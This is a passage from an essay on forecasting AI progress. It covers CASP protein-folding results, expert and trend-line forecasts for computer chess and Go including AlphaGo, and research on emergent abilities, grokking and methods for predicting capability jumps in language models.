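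Sosnick (2023), in *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker...*, explains that AlphaFold first lets the amino acids float freely and joins them into a chain only after they are in place. This is physically impossible for a real protein, whose chain cannot pass through itself, and simulations that respect this limit easily get stuck.

In 2008 the organisers added a category for refining rough predictions, on the assumption that only physics-based methods could achieve atomic accuracy. In 2021 they conceded that this assumption now looked incorrect. They had thought that methods based on comparing sequences could go no further than they already had.

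Contact precision did not reflect this second advance, since it hardly changed between 2018 and 2020. The organisers suggested that this was because researchers had turned to predicting distances. Someone who had correctly relied on the contact score in 2016 would have seen a new plateau just as the predicted structures improved most.

### A forecast made during the turn

AlQuraishi's article of December 2018 is a good test of how well an informed person could judge progress at the time. He wrote that if the pace of improvement continued, with AlphaFold included, the average GDT_TS might reach about 85 "in two CASPs, i.e. four years". He thought people could then call the problem of predicting the overall fold solved. But he saw no firm reason to expect the pace to continue without new ideas, because experimenters were not adding structures at an increasing rate and DeepMind's arrival was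 a one-time boost.

AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4 after two years. Some readers credited AlQuraishi with predicting this, but he denied it in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020). He had expected a median between 70 and 90 in 2022, and scores above 90 for most proteins only in the late 2020s. He might even have called such accuracy impossible without simulating the physics.

He had still done far better than anyone who projected the old flat curve forward, because he recognised that the field had left its plateau and based his forecast on the recent pace. Judging by the group that came second in 2020, he thought his forecast for 2022 would have been about right for everyone except DeepMind.

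The jump that surprised AlQuraishi was modest on the GDT_TS scale. For proteins without templates, the average rose by 12.8 points between 2016 and 2018. It then rose from 65.7 to about 85 in two years, which would have taken three at the earlier pace. But the last points are the hardest to gain because they depend on small details rather than the overall fold, so he had reasonably expected progress to slow. By his timetable, AlphaFold 2 made about ten years of progress in two.

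### What the 2024 round found

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026; first published online in late 2025) reports on the 2024 round of CASP. By then CASP had added several harder tasks.

| Task | Result in 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Single proteins | Mostly as accurate as experimental error allows; weaker for very large proteins |
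| Groups of proteins that bind together | Huge gain in 2022, little since |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Poor for three of eight |
| RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA | Poor without a template; deep learning no better than older methods |
| Position of a drug-like molecule on a protein | Within about 1 ångström in roughly half of cases |
| Strength with which such a molecule binds | Very poor, even when groups had the experimental structure |
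| Molecules with several shapes | Accurate for a previously unknown shape in one of ten cases |

The score for single proteins has stopped rising because it has almost reached the maximum, while the score for RNA is flat because prediction methods do not work well on it. For groups of proteins, *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* finds moderate progress since 2022, with the best average score rising from 0.55 to 0.59 out of 1.

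The organisers wrote that "things seem to have stalled" and asked whether the deep learning revolution in their field was over, but they did not think it was. They blamed the trouble with RNA mainly on a shortage of known structures, of which experimenters released only 116 in 2024. The OpenBind project aims to measure 500,000 structures involving drug-like molecules in five years. The organisers also expected gains from combining neural networks with physics, an approach that had produced the best results for RNA and antibodies.

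*Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, a 2026 essay by couteiral, a researcher in the field, gives a less hopeful explanation. Correlated mutations reveal a great deal about a single protein, but a drug has no evolutionary history, so it leaves no such record. The essay describes a test of four leading programs on a protein that binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. The experimenters changed every amino acid in the binding site to the smallest kind, which removed the parts that hold ATP in place. All four programs still put ATP exactly where it had been, so they seem to have learned where it usually binds but not what holds it there.

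The next round's conference took place in Rome in November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) report for the news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's program runs several prediction methods side by side and picks the best result. First places show only that a team beat its rivals, not whether scores for RNA and for molecules with several shapes have started to rise.

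## Why many experts' dates for Go were worse than a trend line

Progress in computer Go was easier to follow than progress in protein structure prediction, which before 2016 didn't show in the headline score. Go players rank one another on a detailed scale, and programs had been climbing it by about one grade a year. In 2012, anyone could have extended that trend to estimate roughly when programs would catch up with the best professionals. Many eminent computer scientists expected it to take far longer, partly because they remembered that an earlier generation had promised too much about chess.

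### Early forecasts about chess

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Simon had read the text to operations researchers at a banquet in November 1957. One chess programmer, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, recalled laughing at the forecast "because I knew too much about chess".

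In 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, bet the AI researchers Donald Michie and John McCarthy £500 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. In 1973 he wrote that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book", in a passage reproduced on the book-trading site PaperBackSwap. He won the bet in 1978 by beating a program, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. In 1984 a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the museum's *Endgame*.

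IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Simon and Newell's prediction had been thirty years too early, but what Levy had called science fiction happened only 24 years later. Chess was therefore as much a reason to avoid pessimism as optimism. Levy revised his forecast and correctly named 1997 as the first year in which a program would win a match against a reigning champion, but other people mostly remembered Simon and Newell's mistake.

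### The show of hands in June 2012

About 1,050 people met in San Francisco in June 2012 to mark the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. According to Communications of the ACM, they included 33 winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. During a panel discussion, someone asked when a computer would beat the best human players at Go. The question went first to Ken Thompson, who had helped invent the Unix operating system and built champion chess programs.

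Thompson recalled that participants at a computer chess championship around 1980 had guessed when a program would beat the world champion, and that everyone but him had been far too optimistic. He then gave a very pessimistic opinion about Go. The moderator asked for a show of hands, counting down from ninety years in tens. At "less than ten years", one man still had his hand up, and the audience laughed. A program beat a professional player on equal terms three years and four months later, and one of the best players in the world five months after that.

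Thompson himself had predicted a date of 2011 for chess, fourteen years after Deep Blue's victory, so the audience could just as well have taken his story as a warning against pessimism.

The vote is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the question was ambiguous. "Ninety years" could mean "within ninety years" or "in about ninety years". Someone who expected success in eight or nine years might have raised a hand at "ten" and lowered it at "less than ten", taking the last option to mean "very soon". Many people never raised a hand, and counting down from a high number tends to produce high answers. Most of the audience didn't work on Go. Still, the vote shows that hardly anyone in a room of distinguished computer scientists would publicly predict success in under ten years just after a famous colleague had advised against it.

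### Forecasts from people who built game programs

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround more territory than their opponent. Deep Blue examined every sequence of chess moves to a certain depth and scored the resulting positions, largely by counting pieces. Both steps are harder in Go. A player has about 200 possible moves at each turn, nearly ten times as many as in chess. Counting stones is little help until a program has worked out which of them the opponent can still capture.

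Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, thought the same approach would work anyway. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he predicted a machine of world-champion strength within ten years. He expected it to be a million times as fast as Deep Blue, with a factor of 100 each from better chips, from running 480 of them together, and from ten more years of hardware progress. He also thought known shortcuts for discarding bad moves could reduce the effective number of choices per turn from 200 to its fourth root, or about four.

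Hsu predicted the date correctly but was wrong about the method. *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post that reprints part of a Wired article, reports his view that a rival technique based on random games would play no significant role in beating the best humans, but the program that succeeded used that technique. His forecast still had a sound basis because it relied on the growth of computing power, which more than one method could use.

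In the same Wired article, the journalist asked Rémi Coulom, who had written the leading program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a head start. "I think maybe ten years," he answered, adding that he did not like to make predictions. The journalist thought even this might be too optimistic. Levy was more pessimistic, recalling in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that he had been telling people to expect a Go program of world-champion strength around 2035.

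### Ranks and handicap stones

Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. When two players are unequal, the weaker one starts with extra stones on the board, roughly one for each amateur grade between them. A 5-dan amateur would give a 1-dan amateur four stones.

computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts amateurs and professionals on one scale. It treats a 1-dan professional as an amateur of 6⅓ dan and each further professional grade as a third of a stone, so a 9-dan professional stands at 9 dan on the amateur scale too. It values a handicap of four stones at three and a half. These conversions are rough, since countries and websites award ranks differently.

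On this scale, programs had been improving for a long time. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* puts the average gain at about one stone a year over three decades, though progress was uneven. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compiles the results of challenge matches in which the year's best program took a large handicap against strong teenage players. The smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and did not change at all during a different three-year period. People who asked only whether a program could beat a professional on equal terms missed this progress, because the answer was no every year.

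### Why faster processors barely helped, and then did

From about 2000 to 2006, Go programs gained little from faster processors. Suppose a program has 200 possible moves each turn and discards enough bad ones to cut the effective number to the square root, about 14. Looking one move further ahead then takes 14 times as much computing. If processors double in speed every two years, that increase takes between seven and eight years. Chess programs needed only a sixfold increase, which takes about five years, and the extra move made them measurably stronger. A Go program that looked one move further still had no reliable way to judge the resulting position.

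*Monte Carlo tree search*, which programmers introduced around 2006, avoids the need for such a judgement. The program plays out the rest of the game at random and counts who won, since a finished game is easy to score. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, break the method into four steps, which the program repeats until its time runs out:

1. It starts from the current position and follows a promising line through the tree of moves it has examined so far.
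2. From the end of that line, it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game is over.
3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every position along the line and forgets the random moves.
4. It adds one new position to the tree.

If the program wins 73 per cent of random games after move A and 54 per cent after move B, A is probably better. The program plays most of its later games from moves that have done well, and some from moves it has hardly tried.

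This method can use all the computing power available. With 100 random games for a move, the measured share of wins is typically off by five percentage points, so the program cannot distinguish a 52 per cent move from a 50 per cent one. With 10,000 games, the typical error is half a point. Processors can play separate games at the same time. Grace found that doubling the computing power added about 100 Elo points, enough for a program to beat a copy of itself with half the power about 65 per cent of the time, although each further doubling helped less.

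In 1997 John Tromp, a researcher and an amateur of about 1 dan, thought other enthusiasts were too optimistic about computer Go. He bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that he beat one program four games to none in 2010 and collected his money, but lost to another program, Zen19, three games to one in January 2012.

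### Extending the line from 2012

Zen19 played on KGS, a website where people and programs earn ranks on the same scale. Its rank was 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. With the best professionals at 9 dan and a gain of one stone a year, the calculation is short:

(9 − 5) / 1 = 4 years, or 2016

Both the starting point and the rate are open to dispute. Readers of the 2012 article objected that 5 dan on KGS was worth only about 3 dan in European tournaments. But American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012) reports that Zen beat a 9-dan professional that March with a four-stone handicap, which suggests a strength of at least 5½ dan, though this was only one game.

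| Assumption | Stones to go in 2012 | Stones gained a year | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KGS rank, long-run pace | 4 | 1 | 2016 |
| KGS rank, Zen19's pace since 2009 | 4 | 1.3 | 2015 |
| European rank, long-run pace | 6 | 1 | 2018 |
| Handicap game, long-run pace | 3.5 | 1 | Late 2015 |

In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita, who also wrote Go programs, published a forecast that extended the trend. According to Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), he expected programs to overtake the best humans in four years, which was one year too early.

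Such arithmetic depends on the method continuing to improve, which some specialists doubted. In March 2012, Althofer wrote in *Provocative Question*, a Go forum discussion, that several programmers had expected Monte Carlo search to reach its limit soon. He had believed them, but after Zen's wins that month he no longer knew what to expect. Another forum member thought a program might first beat a professional on equal terms in about ten years.

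By 2014 the trend line looked less convincing. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that progress had slowed over the previous few years, and programs still usually needed a four-stone handicap against professionals, as they had in 2012. At the old pace of one stone a year, they would have closed the gap in late 2017. Coulom's estimate of ten years implied a gain of about a third of a stone a year, which was fair for someone who gave more weight to the last two years than to the last thirty. But he had no particular reason to expect the slow pace to last another decade.

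The stall ended within months. Late in 2014, programmers began using convolutional networks, the kind that had won the ImageNet contest, to predict the move a strong human player would make. These predictions let Monte Carlo programs concentrate on plausible moves. Two researchers at Facebook built darkforest, which gained two or three grades in a few months and reached 5 dan on KGS. An experimental version of Zen with neural networks briefly reached about 7 dan in January 2016. Anyone following the ranks could see a new rise before the result that made the news.

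### How AlphaGo worked

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo search with two kinds of neural network. A *policy network* suggests moves, so the search can ignore most of the 200 or so legal ones. A *value network* estimates who will win from a given position, which earlier programs had been unable to do.

*AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) explains how DeepMind trained the policy and value networks. The policy network first learned from 30 million moves in games between people, until it predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time, compared with a previous record of 44 per cent. DeepMind then had it play thousands of games against versions of itself, adjusted its weights to favour moves that led to wins, and used the resulting games to train the value network. Even without search, the policy network could beat strong Monte Carlo programs.

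Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won all but one of about 500 games against the leading Go programs, and it still beat them when it gave them a four-stone handicap. In October 2015 a larger version beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, by five games to none. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade, by four games to one.

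| Forecast made | Forecaster | Expected date for beating the best players | Compared with March 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | Piet Hut | Perhaps 2097 or later | About 80 years late |
| 2007 | Feng-Hsiung Hsu | By 2017 | Right |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | 2015 | One year early |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | About 2024 | Eight years late |
| Up to 2016 | David Levy | About 2035 | Nineteen years late |

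Levy's reasoning resembles Bar-Hillel's argument about translation. Levy knew that strong players often cannot explain why a move is good, and he asked how programmers could make rapid progress if they could not get that knowledge from the experts. AlphaGo's developers did not need the explanations, because the networks learned from the moves.

The table is not a fair sample of expert opinion. Nobody had surveyed specialists systematically, as Brundage points out, and people retold the pessimistic forecasts because they made the victory more striking. Early in 2015 he asked Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. Amateurs had also made good forecasts long before. Finney (1997), in *Re: Computers and games*, reported that players of an online betting game gave a computer about a 60 per cent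 chance of becoming Go champion before 2020.

### How much of the jump came from hardware and effort

Miles Brundage, who studied progress in AI, published his analysis the day before the match with Lee. He argued that AlphaGo looked less sudden given the resources DeepMind had put into it. Fifteen to twenty people had worked on the program, whereas most of its rivals came from one or two people or a small university group. DeepMind had also collected a large set of games from KGS for training.

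Hardware made the biggest difference. Zen had beaten the 9-dan professional in 2012 on four PCs, and Brundage found no earlier program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. AlphaGo used 1,202 of them against Fan Hui, along with 176 graphics processors. DeepMind had tested many configurations with only two seconds of thinking time per move:

| Version of AlphaGo | Ordinary processors | Graphics processors | Elo rating |
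| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest | 48 | 1 | About 2,200 |
| Largest | 1,920 | 280 | Well over 3,000 |

The smallest version of AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and the published version of Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the latest experimental version of Zen. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was probably better than its rivals on equal hardware, but by much less than the headlines suggested.

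Grace's figures allow a rough estimate of how much hardware alone could have improved the older programs. Going from 36 processors to 1,920 takes between five and six doublings. At 100 Elo points per doubling, which is generous because the gains shrink, Crazy Stone would have gained fewer than 600 points, but the largest AlphaGo was over 800 points ahead. That leaves a gap of more than 200 points. A player with that lead would win about three games in four, so the networks must have contributed a good deal. This estimate mixes ratings from different tests and leaves out AlphaGo's graphics processors, which Crazy Stone could not use.

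Brundage also concluded, more generally, that human skill may cover only a narrow band of the possible range, since extra hardware had taken the same program from amateur to professional strength. He suggested that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, the same methods might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one leap.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, seems to contradict him. She estimates that programs took more than thirty years to get from beginner level, which they had passed by 1987, to superhuman level in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. But the two claims are about different parts of the scale. There are 38 grades from 30 kyu to 9 dan, so a program that gains one a year needs decades to climb them. Only about four of those grades separate a strong amateur from the best professionals, so the range is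 narrow for someone who starts paying attention when programs can already beat good amateurs.

### The specialists who were surprised

David Fotland, who had been writing Go programs since the 1980s, said in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* that the leap was "completely unexpected and unprecedented". Jonathan Schaeffer, whose group had developed another leading program, called it a huge leap forward. Both still expected Lee Sedol to win. Brundage extended DeepMind's hardware results to about five minutes of thinking per move, arrived at a rating close to Lee's and gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning.

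Fotland and Schaeffer had good reason to be surprised. A program that can give its closest rivals four stones is more than three years ahead of them at the usual pace, and no Go program had opened such a lead in a single step since the rise of Monte Carlo search. As in the other cases, the size of the jump relative to human players depends on the baseline. In spring 2014, programs were about 3.5 stones below the top professionals, and AlphaGo closed that gap in two years. That put it about a year and a half ahead of a trend of one stone a year, and eight years ahead of the pace implied by Coulom's forecast.

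Better records of the two years before AlphaGo would help to choose between these figures. Yamashita's *CGOS max rating graph* (2020) plots the highest ratings on a server where programs play one another. It shows slow gains from 2006 to 2012 and a big jump in 2016 on the full-sized board, but the server was offline from 2012 to 2015, so some of the jump may have happened earlier.

The trend line gave a better date than Coulom or Levy, but part of its accuracy was luck. Progress had fallen behind the line by 2014, and a large company then joined with more people and computers than the field had ever had. Zen's later results suggest that small teams would not have been far behind. In the summer of 2016, *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* (Uberdude) reported that Zen had beaten a 6-dan professional with a two-stone handicap. *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting* (Morawiecki and Kato,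 2017) discusses its narrow loss the following March to Mi Yuting, one of China's best players. But by then Zen had its own value network and a corporate sponsor, so nobody can say how strong it would have been in 2017 if DeepMind had never tried Go.

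## How steady improvement produces a flat score and then a jump

Whether a program can beat a Go professional is a yes-or-no question, so programs could improve by about a grade a year for decades without changing the answer. Many tests of AI systems also give no credit for partial success. These tests are *threshold measures*, meaning their scores stay near zero until the underlying ability is high.

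In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this pattern to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps slightly higher with each week of training, but someone who records only whether the jump succeeds sees a long run of failures and then sudden success.

### Twenty steps in a row

If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p* to the power 20. That is about 1 per cent if *p* is 0.80, 12 per cent at 0.90, 36 per cent at 0.95 and 82 per cent at 0.99.

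The table follows an imaginary program that starts by getting 80 per cent of steps wrong and halves its error rate every year.

| Year | Error rate per step | Average steps right, out of 20 | Whole task right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 4 | Practically never |
| 1 | 40% | 12 | 0.004% |
| 2 | 20% | 16 | 1% |
| 3 | 10% | 18 | 12% |
| 4 | 5% | 19 | 36% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 19.5 | 60% |
| 6 | 1.25% | 19.75 | 78% |

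The program improves at the same rate throughout, but its score on the whole task barely moves for two years and then rises by about 59 points over the next three. Most of its improvement on single steps comes during the flat years. A bigger test would help only a little, because in year 1 a tester would need about 27,000 problems to expect one success.

Real errors are not independent. An early mistake can ruin every later step, and a program that checks its work can recover from some mistakes. These effects change the shape of the curve, but a test that requires many steps to all be correct will still hide much of the early progress.

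### Abilities that appear with scale

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples of abilities that large language models had and smaller ones lacked. They called these abilities *emergent* and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes results from a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at every size up to about 7 billion weights, then rose sharply at 13 billion. Google's LaMDA began to improve only at 68 billion weights, with about five times as much training computation as the 13-billion-weight GPT-3. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while several with 70 billion or more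 did much better. The scores stayed flat as model size increased, not as years passed, since OpenAI trained all the sizes of GPT-3 for the same project.

One flat score did mislead specialists. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size. Its developers suggested that the design might be at fault, because GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, and proposed training a model of similar size that works in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat guessing with the left-to-right design and about eight times GPT-3's training computation. GPT-3's developers seem to have mistaken a shortage of computing power for a limit of the method, which is a different error from Lighthill's, who thought the problem itself was the obstacle when the method was.

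### The choice of measure

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. (Rylan Schaeffer of Stanford is not the Jonathan Schaeffer who wrote about computer Go.) The reasoning is the same as in the 20-step calculation, with each digit or word of an answer counting as a step. The researchers tested this argument in three ways.

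"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" re-scored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models of different sizes. The usual score, exact match, gives credit only if the whole answer is right. The paper replaced it with edit distance, which counts how many digits someone would have to change, add or remove to correct the answer. If the right answer is 6,458, then 6,448 is one digit away and 1,003 is four digits away, but exact match gives both zero. Measured by edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size. The paper also used exact match on many more test problems and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance.

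The researchers' second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the examples in Wei and colleagues' paper. Sudden gains appeared under at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring methods. More than 92 per cent of the cases that Wei had listed by hand used either exact match or a multiple-choice score that counts only whether the right option came first. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two scores. The researchers also rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

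"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" deliberately produced jumps in image recognition, where nobody had reported any. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually with size, but seemed to jump when success required classifying several characters in a row correctly. This shows that scoring can create a jump, though the paper adds that language models may also have real ones.

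Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He also pointed out that nobody had used a smooth measure to predict when the exact score would rise. He and his colleagues had found on six BIG-Bench tasks that the probability of the right answer improved while accuracy was still near chance, but they could not predict from this where accuracy would rise sharply. On one of the six, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, even the smooth measure bent sharply.

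Both sides therefore accept that a model can improve before its accuracy does. Wei's second point matters more for predicting when a jump will come, because researchers can't use a smooth curve as a warning if they find it only afterwards.

### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch and tested them on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. They compared scores with each model's *loss* rather than its size. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On eight sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. For the exam questions, they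 also tracked the probability that models gave to the right answer, which began to rise at the same point.

The Brier score improved before that point, but the improvement was not progress on the questions. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question, and puts 70 per cent on one option at random and 10 per cent on each of the others, has an average Brier score of 1.02, where lower is better. If it learns only to be less confident and gives each option 25 per cent, its score improves to 0.75. A smooth measure can therefore improve without any hidden progress on the questions, which weakens the evidence from LaMDA's rescored answers.

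Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that jumps can also come from chance differences between training runs. They trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in the random choices made at the start of training, yet at many sizes they split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with model size.

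Most studies train one model per size because training is expensive. Suppose the chance that a model learns an ability is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five increasing sizes. More often than not, one run at each size will give only failures up to some size and only successes above it, or the same result at every size. If the results switch from failure to success, the ability will seem to require a particular size, even though the chance of learning it rose steadily.

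Zhao and colleagues saw a similar split in a real language model with 500 million weights after resetting its last layer and retraining it 80 times on a mix of news and exam questions. One group of models scored near zero because they did not choose a valid option. The others scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Part of the jump on such exams therefore comes from learning the answer format, which is weak evidence of subject knowledge.

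In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside Pythia, a public model, during training. They used five sizes of the model, with ten differently initialised copies of each. On tasks such as repeating an earlier sequence, the probability of the right next word stayed tiny and then jumped between two saved versions, at a different time in each copy. Larger models jumped earlier on average.

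When the score jumped, the model's attention also shifted to different earlier words. The researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 components from the version just after the jump into the version just before it, and the earlier version then showed most of the gain. This is good evidence of a real internal change, although the tasks were simple and the largest model had only 410 million weights.

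*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before anyone calls a jump real, including a continuous score, differently worded prompts and a test without worked examples in the prompt. The last check matters because Lu and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of learning from such examples, memory and knowledge of language.

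### When learning itself looks stalled

A single network's score can also stay flat for a long time during training. In 2022, Power and colleagues described one form of this, known as *grokking*, in networks learning arithmetic in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. Accuracy on new problems stayed near chance long after the networks had mastered the training problems, then rose fairly quickly to almost perfect.

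Neel Nanda and colleagues looked for progress during the stall by splitting a network's output into a part that follows the correct rule and a remainder. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) explains how to use the split. If the rule-following part alone makes fewer errors on new problems while the full network still fails, the rule has begun to form. The remainder's performance on the training problems shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

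A network can therefore learn the rule before it scores well. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple case in which a network already gives the useful feature nearly the right weight, but what it learned from irrelevant details keeps its accuracy on new examples below the required level.

Learning *parity* gives an even clearer example. Suppose each example is a row of 50 ones and zeros, and the answer depends on whether three particular positions contain an odd number of ones. The network must find those three positions among 19,600 possible sets. Finding one or two of them doesn't improve its predictions, because the count is still equally likely to be odd or even. Minsky and Papert also used parity to show the limits of perceptrons, but in their version every position mattered.

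*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) reports that many kinds of network can learn tasks in which only a few input positions matter, and that their error stays flat before it suddenly drops. Training pushes the weights on the relevant positions slightly harder than the others, and this difference builds up long before it affects the error. The sudden drop looks like the result of trying sets of positions at random until one works, but the paper's analysis rules this out.

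Researchers could not have used these measures to forecast success on an unsolved problem. They can compare the weights on relevant and irrelevant positions only if they already know which positions are relevant, which is what the network has to learn. Splitting a network's output by the correct rule likewise requires knowing the rule. In one task in *Mapping the Emergence*, for example, the right answers form a checkerboard of 48 by 48 squares, and the researchers could make the split directly because they knew the pattern.

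*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that don't depend on the structure of the task, and reports that they reveal hidden progress on parity, clock arithmetic and a related algebra problem. These measures are harder to interpret than the specialised ones. Researchers already knew that networks could learn all three tasks, so the results don't show how often the measures would suggest progress in a network that never succeeds.

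### Predicting a jump beforehand

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) describes PassUntil, a method for measuring very low success rates. It generates answers to a problem until one or two are right, then estimates the success rate from the number of attempts. This could distinguish a rate of 0.004 per cent from zero, so researchers could track the improvement in the early rows of the 20-step table. The method doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time.

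For multiple-choice tests, the obvious alternative is to track the probability of the right answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined why this gives poor forecasts, using five families of models and 12 tests. For about 90 per cent of one set of science questions, this probability rose closely with training computation. The figure fell to about 40 per cent when the researchers measured the probability relative to the other options.

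Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the right answer's probability from 1 to 3 per cent, but also raises a wrong option's from 0.5 to 4 per cent. The right answer is three times as likely as before, but the model now gets the question wrong. Forecasters therefore have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too, even if they switch from accuracy to the Brier score.

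Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt to predict jumps in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They took versions of a 3-billion-weight model saved during general training, nearly all of which performed at or near chance. They then *fine-tuned* these versions, training them further on different numbers of examples of one task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at an earlier stage of general training, and more examples moved that point earlier still. The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning. They checked this prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion weights.

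The method worked using models trained with about a quarter to half of the computation needed for success. The last column converts this to time, assuming developers quadruple their training computation every year.

| Test | Computation needed for success, relative to the models used for the forecast | Warning at fourfold growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU exam questions | 4.3 times | About a year |
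| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 3.9 times | About a year |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times | About seven months |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times | Under six months |

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance using models trained with a thousandth of the computation. At the same growth rate, that would give about five years' warning. But these forecasts covered tasks where the smaller models had already begun to succeed, and the first success is much harder to predict than later improvement.

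Snell and colleagues also tried a hard programming test on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16 per cent of problems. They predicted that a model in the same series would begin to succeed at about 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion). Nobody can test the prediction, because Meta released nothing larger than 70 billion in that series. Later models learned to program well, but with different training data and methods.

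All four successful forecasts were for tests that larger models had already passed when the researchers chose them, so the study does not show how often the method would predict a jump that never comes. Fine-tuning also requires solved examples, which are easy to find for school mathematics but do not exist for a problem that nobody has solved.

### Flat scores with no known progress behind them

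Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by how scores changed with model size. On some tasks, even the largest models of 2022 did no better than guessing. These included eight of the 13 visual reasoning tasks, which is unsurprising for models trained on text. The researchers thought such tasks were good candidates for future jumps, but warned that some abilities might never appear.

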